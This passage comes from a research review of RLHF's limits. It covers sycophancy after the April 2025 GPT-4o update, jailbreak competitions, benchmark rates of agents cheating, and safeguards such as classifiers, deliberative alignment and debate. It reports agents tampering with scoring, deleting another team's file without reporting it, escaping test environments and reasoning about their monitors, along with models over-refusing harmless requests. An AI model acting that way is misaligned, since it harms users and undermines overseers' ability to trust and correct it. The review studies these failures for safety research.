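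These experiments used bad data that the researchers had chosen, and all the fine-tuning was supervised. The closest evidence on RLHF is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of misalignment arising in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that the study found the same pattern after RLHF, with the model still misbehaving in some contexts. This case is more natural than a planted trigger, which weakens the objection. It also suggests that good behaviour on ordinary chat questions is weak evidence of how an RLHF model behaves in settings unlike a chat.

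### Whether the weakness belongs to RLHF

Few of these studies isolate RLHF. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma that Qi and colleagues examined had undergone supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, and either stage could have produced the stock refusals. Meta used DPO instead of reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. All the recovery training was supervised. Lyu and colleagues derive shallowness for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Young derives it for the RLHF objective. The theories therefore point to a shared feature of these methods, which all teach a model mostly from answers that are good from the first word or soon become so.

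Comparisons between models don't point to RLHF in particular as the cause either. When Bach and colleagues attacked the openings of answers, they succeeded 23.0% of the time against Llama 2, which was trained with the classic RLHF recipe, compared with 85.9% against Qwen 2.5 and 90.1% against Llama 3.1. This doesn't show that RLHF goes deeper than DPO, because Meta changed its data and its attitude to refusals as well as the algorithm between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. But the results are evidence against the idea that replacing RLHF with a simpler form of preference training would fix this vulnerability.

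RLHF might have an advantage here, because the policy learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's. Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference using supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, the original prompt brought out bad behaviour 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them, and slightly altered prompts no longer brought it out. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially, but Qwen3-32B did not.

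## Records of deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used models that were small, old or built for the experiment. Records of deployed models cover the systems people use, and they can reveal faults that no experimenter thought to look for. These records include developers' safety reports, tests by outside companies and accounts of incidents.

These records rarely show why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better aligned than its predecessor, and mentions changes at stages from the initial training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Such a model's successes and failures could come from human comparisons, another stage of training or a filter outside the model, so we can't attribute either to RLHF alone. In one case, though, a developer explained which parts of training it had changed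 just before its model's behaviour got worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

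OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. For each major update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. How the finished model behaves depends on the weight given to each signal.

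The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

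A calculation with made-up numbers shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the starting model flatters the user 30% of the time, β is 0.25, and the combined reward scores flattering answers 0.35 points below candid ones. RLHF then reduces flattery to 10%, by the formula used earlier for endorsing false claims. Now suppose three changes each shift the reward by 0.15 points in favour of flattery. Any one of them alone raises the rate to 16%, still well below the starting model's. All three together put flattering answers 0.1 points above candid ones and raise the rate to 39%.

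OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. The results of the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with harm caused by malicious users, but in this case the user was often the person at risk.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. The users seemed to like the new model. But experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that a developer needs an independent measure to tell whether a policy has gone past its peak. The A/B test was only partly independent, because its thumbs-up ratings were the same kind of signal that training had just optimised.

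Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against good test results and happy users. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

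OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over issues such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early. Besides these changes to testing, the company had promised changes to training in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. These included revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted for much more.

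### Ratings by users and comparisons by annotators

Training on thumbs-up ratings counts as RLHF, since the reward comes from human judgements of the model's outputs. But a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is usually judging an answer to their own question, without an annotator's instructions or another answer to compare it with. Users often know better than an annotator whether an answer helped them, but they also have more reason to like answers that agree with them.

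Users may also rate a response before they know its consequences. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for an impulsive decision may press thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Annotators comparing responses wouldn't see the regret either, but they can follow an instruction to mark down reckless advice.

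The GPT-4o case is therefore strong evidence that users' approval is a poor training target without something to counterbalance it, but weak evidence about comparisons by trained annotators. OpenAI didn't explain what its primary reward signal consisted of. If it came largely from annotators, then their feedback had been limiting the faults of user feedback.

The case also differs from the usual picture of fragility, because neither an attacker nor a slight change of situation caused the failure. Training worked, but the reward was wrong. Still, OpenAI's seemingly minor adjustments to its rewards were enough to undo a restraint that earlier versions had. Good behaviour that depends on the balance of several rewards has to be checked again whenever that balance changes.

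### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Simple refusal tests are now too easy to show differences between the best models. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, had nearly perfect results on election requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's older tests had the same problem, so it built harder ones from the kinds of real conversation that its existing models handled badly.

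On these harder tests, Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary, judgemental warnings. Bai and colleagues' early models had become harmless partly by refusing too much, so an improvement on both measures is better evidence of progress than an improvement on one. OpenAI ran the tests without its external safeguards, so they measure the trained model itself. They don't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

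Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, is an independent comparison of many developers' models. It introduces an index that combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common techniques for getting round refusals. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. It gives refusals more weight than helpfulness because it includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

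For its index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out what a motivated attacker would face, but a closed model's lead could come from a filter instead of its training. Artificial Analysis has also left sycophancy and deception for future versions of the index, so the current scores don't measure honesty.

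Competitions in which people attack models for prize money give a better idea of how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, includes one from November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

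Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. So the attacks took some skill or persistence, which is evidence against the claim that anyone can break a current model with a slight change of wording. But those who did succeed could do it many times, averaging 133 successes each.

Low success rates per attempt can also be misleading. On Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one in 50 would succeed 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never work, so these are rough upper estimates. Because repeated attempts can succeed, a developer might not want to rely on refusals alone for the most dangerous requests.

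### Sycophancy in recent use

In a May 2026 post, the programmer and blogger Willison quotes from Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which measured sycophancy in real conversations. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

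These subjects often have no agreed right answer, and the user may be emotionally involved. They are also hard for human raters to judge, because raters can't look up whether someone should leave their partner. If raters can't tell frank advice from tactless advice, a model will learn little about the difference from their comparisons.

Anthropic's 9% looks very low compared with the rate for the small open models in Yang and colleagues' study, which gave sycophantic personal advice 74% to 88% of the time. Much of the gap could come from definitions, since Yang and colleagues used a broad one that an ordinary sympathetic reply might well meet. They also chose the questions themselves, while Anthropic used whatever people asked. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's sycophancy test. The three figures can't be used to rank the models, but they all suggest that sycophancy persists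 in models trained well after the GPT-4o episode.

### How often agents cheat

Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as editing files, running programs or using websites. Their work differs most from the chats that human raters compare. A rater can read two short answers in full, but not every step of a long software task. An agent can therefore produce a good result in a way the rater would have objected to.

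Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests for this directly by giving an agent an ordinary task and checking whether it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this, so someone who checked only the amount of free space would have approved.

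The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
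| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which just excludes the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Gemini 4 Neon at the other. But sampling error can't explain the difference between 1% and 50%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and OpenAI's system card describes a collaboration with it on prompt injection. These ties are a reason for other groups to repeat the work, though there is no sign that they affected the results.

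In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one model cheated under ordinary instructions. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which required legitimate solutions, listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more often with added instructions. So most models could follow the rule when it was stated, but hadn't learned to apply it unprompted, and some didn't reliably follow it even when it was stated.

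Estimates of cheating also depend on how well researchers can detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read everything an agent did and look for steps outside the rules. The institute warns that this monitor may miss some cases, and treats its results as lower bounds.

Tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, so user reports are a useful supplement. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from places where programmers discuss their work, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness was the largest category, at 43.4% of reports. Destructive actions accounted for 17.2%, sycophancy for 9.1% and reward hacking for 6.0%. About four in five incidents caused no damage or only a recoverable loss, while 121 were severe. Nobody has verified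 the reports, and we don't know how many tasks went well, so we can't use them to estimate how common misbehaviour is. They do suggest that agents doing more than the user wanted is a more common complaint than flattery.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves disclosed the most serious cases, in which agents had left their test environments and acted on outside systems without permission.

OpenAI reports that its newer models misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publishing it to stress that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. The card also reports that Astra sometimes reasons about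 how it will be graded or monitored, and that it can control what its written reasoning reveals better than Sol could. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that o3's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

### Why the results differ so much

All of these developers probably use some form of preference training, yet their models cheat at very different rates. So how often a model cheats depends either on how developers do the training or on what they add to it.

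The differences between models from the same developer are almost as large. Scores for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's score fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. A company's general attitude to safety can't explain such differences, and they are too large to treat one model's score as typical of its developer. But the models may differ in size and ability as well as training, and neither company has published an experiment that separates these factors.

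Filters are unlikely to explain much of the spread in cheating. A filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons won't detect that an agent has deleted another team's file. The agent's training is a more plausible cause, though not necessarily the part that uses human preferences. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards a model for passing tests, and careless scoring can teach it to edit those tests, as happened with the models from Redwood Research. A developer could reduce cheating by fixing the scoring, without collecting new human comparisons.

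Instructions are another possible cause of the spread. Kouremetis found that changing only the wording could reduce cheating by about three quarters, and OpenAI's quickest fix for GPT-4o's flattery was a new system prompt. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how well each model infers rules that its instructions leave out.

Additions to RLHF seem to matter more for misuse and outside attacks. OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to prompt injection partly to training against an automated attacker. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so about 2 attacks in 1,000 succeed instead of 38. In another post, OpenAI writes that its product safeguards, which the test environment lacked, would probably have prevented its own agents' escape in July, though this is the company's own assessment in hindsight.

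The research organisation FAR.AI compared safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Under identical conditions, the safeguards on only two of four leading models held up. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use. On this view, the developers of the weaker models could adopt defences their competitors already have, so the weaker results don't show a limit of current methods.

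A developer's models can do well on one test and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, but they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is easier to explain if each kind of good behaviour depends on whether the developer trained and tested for it than if RLHF makes a model more or less aligned overall.

The tracker could provide better evidence about RLHF if Gray Swan ran it on open models whose developers release a version after each stage of training. If cheating fell after preference training and then rose after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, that would suggest that the scoring of those tasks causes the problem. If cheating stayed high at every stage, human comparisons would seem to do little to prevent it.

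## Comparisons of RLHF alone with RLHF plus other safeguards

If RLHF is insufficient, adding another method should produce a measurable improvement. However, few of the available comparisons start from a model with RLHF alone, and the baseline is often an assistant that already combines several methods.

### AI feedback from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced part of the human feedback with a short list of written principles. They started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts written to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The assistant revised each answer four times, and the researchers used the revisions as data for supervised fine-tuning.

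In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a separate model compared two answers using one of 16 principles and chose the less harmful answer. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on both. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Constitutional AI mainly addresses behaviour in ordinary use. Crowd workers found models trained this way less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. The Constitutional AI models also explained their objections to harmful requests, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals.

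The comparison is biased towards AI feedback, though. The human labels dated from the same period as Anthropic's earlier study and had rewarded evasive answers, while workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better instructions, not from replacing people. Still, rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

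AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh, or told people who sent provocative prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When the AI judge reasoned before choosing between responses, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers partly remedied the over-optimisation by keeping these probabilities between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference.

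*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that written principles work because they state prohibitions. A response either contains malware or doesn't, but which of two responses is better depends on who is asking and why. The paper presents no new experiments, and its main example fits the argument poorly. One of the 16 principles is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", which is a comparison, not a prohibition. Cheng also cites the 2023 sycophancy study as evidence that Claude flatters less than models trained with RLHF, but that study found Claude sycophantic too.

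Developers can now also use a language model to score answers during reinforcement learning, without training a separate reward model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this method with a judge that couldn't look up the right answer. Small models solved school mathematics problems, and a fixed AI judge read each solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters, trained for 150 steps against three judges from the same family.

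| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers accepted in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

None of the 12 pairings of model and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. When Wang rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the problem for that model. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards. In one typical failure, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was right in every step except the last, where the solution gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

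Better judges were harder to fool. A judge's own accuracy seemed to matter more than its lead over the model it supervised, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two. Wang used no KL penalty, so the decline is probably steeper than it would have been with one. But a penalty would only have kept the models near their starting accuracy. AI feedback makes judgements cheaper and easier to specify, but it can fail in the same way as human feedback when the work is hard to judge.

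### Reasoning over a written policy

In Constitutional AI, the judge is given the principles, but the assistant learns only from the resulting labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the assistant the rules themselves. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has a model reason about the policy before answering. After removing the policy from the prompts, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward model that has access to the policy.

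OpenAI reports that its reasoning model o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison covers both durability and ordinary use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its ability to reason at length.

*STAIR* (2025) gives scores for two open reasoning models with and without deliberative alignment. The safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

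| Test | OpenO1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.98 |
| Jailbreaks refined by an attacking model | 0.34 → 0.38 | 0.30 → 0.58 |
| Jailbreaks that misrepresent the request | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.59 |
| School mathematics | 87.4% → 86.6% | 91.3% → 91.1% |

Both models became much safer on plain requests and lost almost no mathematical ability. Their resistance to jailbreaks improved less, and OpenO1's barely improved.

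Open versions of the method can also make a model refuse too much. *STAR-1* (2025) offers a small public dataset based on written policies for eight categories of harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it and a second safety-tuned version called SafePath. Both versions responded safely every time the harmful request was stated directly. When the model had to piece the request together from fragments of a long text, 45% of the STAR-1 version's responses and 18% of SafePath's were unsafe. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% in the original model to 36.4% and 41.2% in the two versions. Teaching a model to reason about safety therefore doesn't always improve both measures, as it did for OpenAI.

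The reinforcement learning stage seems to matter. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that imitating safety reasoning could damage a model's other reasoning, depending on the quality of the examples. A model trained with reinforcement learning was safer in nearly every category of harm than one that only imitated the STAR-1 examples.

Some of the starting model's behaviour remains after both stages. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on reasoning from larger ones and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the model would have written before the training, measured by KL divergence and its internal activity.

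Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the one of eight answers whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. This cut the success rate of three sets of attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores on school mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%, more than the "minimal loss" they describe. These results are what one would expect if deliberative alignment, like RLHF, makes bad answers rarer without removing them.

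### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate model that checks the user's input, the assistant's output, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It doesn't change the assistant. It mainly guards against hostile prompts, and it can block a harmful answer that the assistant might still give.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content about chemical weapons. They used a language model to turn the rules into a large set of example requests and answers, including translations and known jailbreaks, and trained classifiers on these examples. The output classifier updates its estimate of whether an answer is harmful with every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

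Adding the classifiers raised the system's refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. Few other comparisons in the literature on RLHF's limits isolate the effect of an added safeguard so cleanly or find such a large one. The classifiers also increased refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

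People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. No one found a single method that got it to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than the later version, so this result doesn't show that the later version is equally hard to break.

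Anthropic has since reduced the drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot. A detector that uses very little compute first checks the assistant's internal activity and passes only suspicious conversations to a check that uses more. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks, no method drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

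The evidence that reading the request and answer together improves security is weaker. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the first version of the new one. If the two were equally secure, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new version about a quarter of the time. Experts working outside the prize competition also broke an intermediate version completely, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

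Even when a classifier flags few conversations, most of those flags can be mistakes. Suppose 10 in every million conversations are dangerous and the classifier catches nearly all of them. If it flags 0.05% of conversations, that is 500 in every million, and about 490 of them are harmless. A developer can accept this if the ten dangerous conversations could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they contain mild insults. Classifiers therefore suit rare and extreme harms better than the everyday faults that RLHF deals with.

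Safeguards also interrupt more harmless requests when the developer blocks a wider range of topics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In its launch announcement, the company estimated that the safeguards as a whole triggered in under 5% of sessions. In August, a rewritten classifier reduced biology interruptions by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug development remained blocked. Anthropic also acknowledged that a newer classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

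Layers of protection help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose the assistant complies with 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. If every attack that gets past the classifier also works on the assistant, 5% succeed. Some overlap is likely because the classifiers are also fine-tuned language models. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that a detector reading the assistant's internal activity and a separate classifier worked better together than either alone.

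Classifiers add little to RLHF when people find a system's outputs hard to judge. A classifier trained to recognise content about chemical weapons won't detect an unsound legal argument or an error that an agent has hidden.

### Help for human judges

The most direct way to improve RLHF on hard-to-judge work is to improve the judgements. AI tools can look up evidence, point out flaws, or decide the easy cases so that people judge only the rest.

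*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. People had to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and they could search the web to check.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the cases where it was unsure | 89.3% |
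| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Human review improved accuracy only because the researchers used it on the sentences where the AI was least confident. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human verdicts on just those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

The form of help also mattered. Showing people search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong, but they relied on the AI too much when they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, gives the same warning about assistants that "spoon-feed" raters an answer. Stronger assistants can make this overreliance worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment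 in which AI advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

The benefits of AI help faded as people gained experience. Evidence alone eventually stopped helping, and help that steered people more towards an answer became harmful. Jain and colleagues also note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A developer who adds AI help would need to keep checking that it still improves people's judgements.

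None of these studies trained an assistant on the improved judgements. They show that AI help can produce more accurate labels, which is a necessary step, but they did not test how much better the resulting model would be.

### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find an error alone can recognise it once one of the models points it out.

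*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that had to argue for an assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

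Carro and colleagues treat the single adviser as a rough stand-in for the signal in RLHF, where an annotator usually compares two answers and nobody orders the model to defend a false one. The groups were also small. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges for the debate and 80 for the adviser, so the final 9-point gap could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence, but it started from a low level, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

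The results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which a stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the proposer argued alone.

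In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings aren't enough to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

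In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model, kept fixed, as the judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the fraction of the judge's eight votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

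| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with correct answers. Its advantage was larger later in training, when accuracy with the judge alone fell from its peak even as the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. A developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so comparing the two peaks understates the value of debate.

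Debate training introduced a new way to exploit the judge. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

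These are the clearest results so far on repairing the training signal for work that is hard to judge. But the baseline was AI feedback, not human comparisons, and mathematics has definite answers that a critic can challenge. Whether the method works for advice or long software tasks is still unknown.

### What counts as RLHF

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the method's problems into two kinds. Tractable problems can be solved by improving RLHF, while fundamental ones need a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp and depends on how broadly "RLHF" is defined.

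| Addition | RLHF, if people must supply the judgements? | RLHF, if a model may supply them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence or critiques for human judges | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Partly, since people still judge helpfulness | Yes |
| Debate with an AI judge | No | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment | No | Partly, in its last stage |
| Input and output classifiers | No | No |

Reward model ensembles and the penalty for agreeing with false claims are also changes to RLHF itself, because both only adjust the reward. Training a model to recover from a harmful opening to its response is a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning.

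Casper and colleagues' classification shows how much the answer depends on what counts as RLHF. They call people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks a fundamental problem, but list AI help for evaluators among the ways to improve RLHF. If such help worked well enough, RLHF would solve a problem that by their definition it can't. Someone who counts this help as part of RLHF could therefore accept all the results on debate and still say that RLHF is sufficient when done properly.

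Classifiers are not part of RLHF under either definition, and adding them raised the refusal of new jailbreaks from 14% to over 95%. This is strong evidence that training the assistant was not enough to stop attacks that seek help with weapons.

Under the wider definition, the AI judge's faults also count as faults of RLHF. When Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had their judge reason before choosing, they used a model that RLHF had trained to be helpful. Such a judge may have learned to favour whatever pleased its human raters, and can pass that preference on to the next model without any person expressing it again. Casper and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. They argue that AI feedback can't be a complete solution to alignment, because developers must first make sure the model giving the feedback is aligned.

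## Researchers' judgements: fragile, or sound but incomplete

Researchers were arguing about the limits of RLHF before most of the evidence above existed. Their opinions add little where an experiment has answered the same question, but opinions are often all that is available about AI systems more capable than today's. They deserve more weight when they come with reasons and predictions that later results could contradict.

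### Tractable and fundamental problems

In a 2023 survey of more than 250 papers, Casper and colleagues describe 23 problems with RLHF. They classify 13 as tractable within RLHF and 10 as fundamental.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

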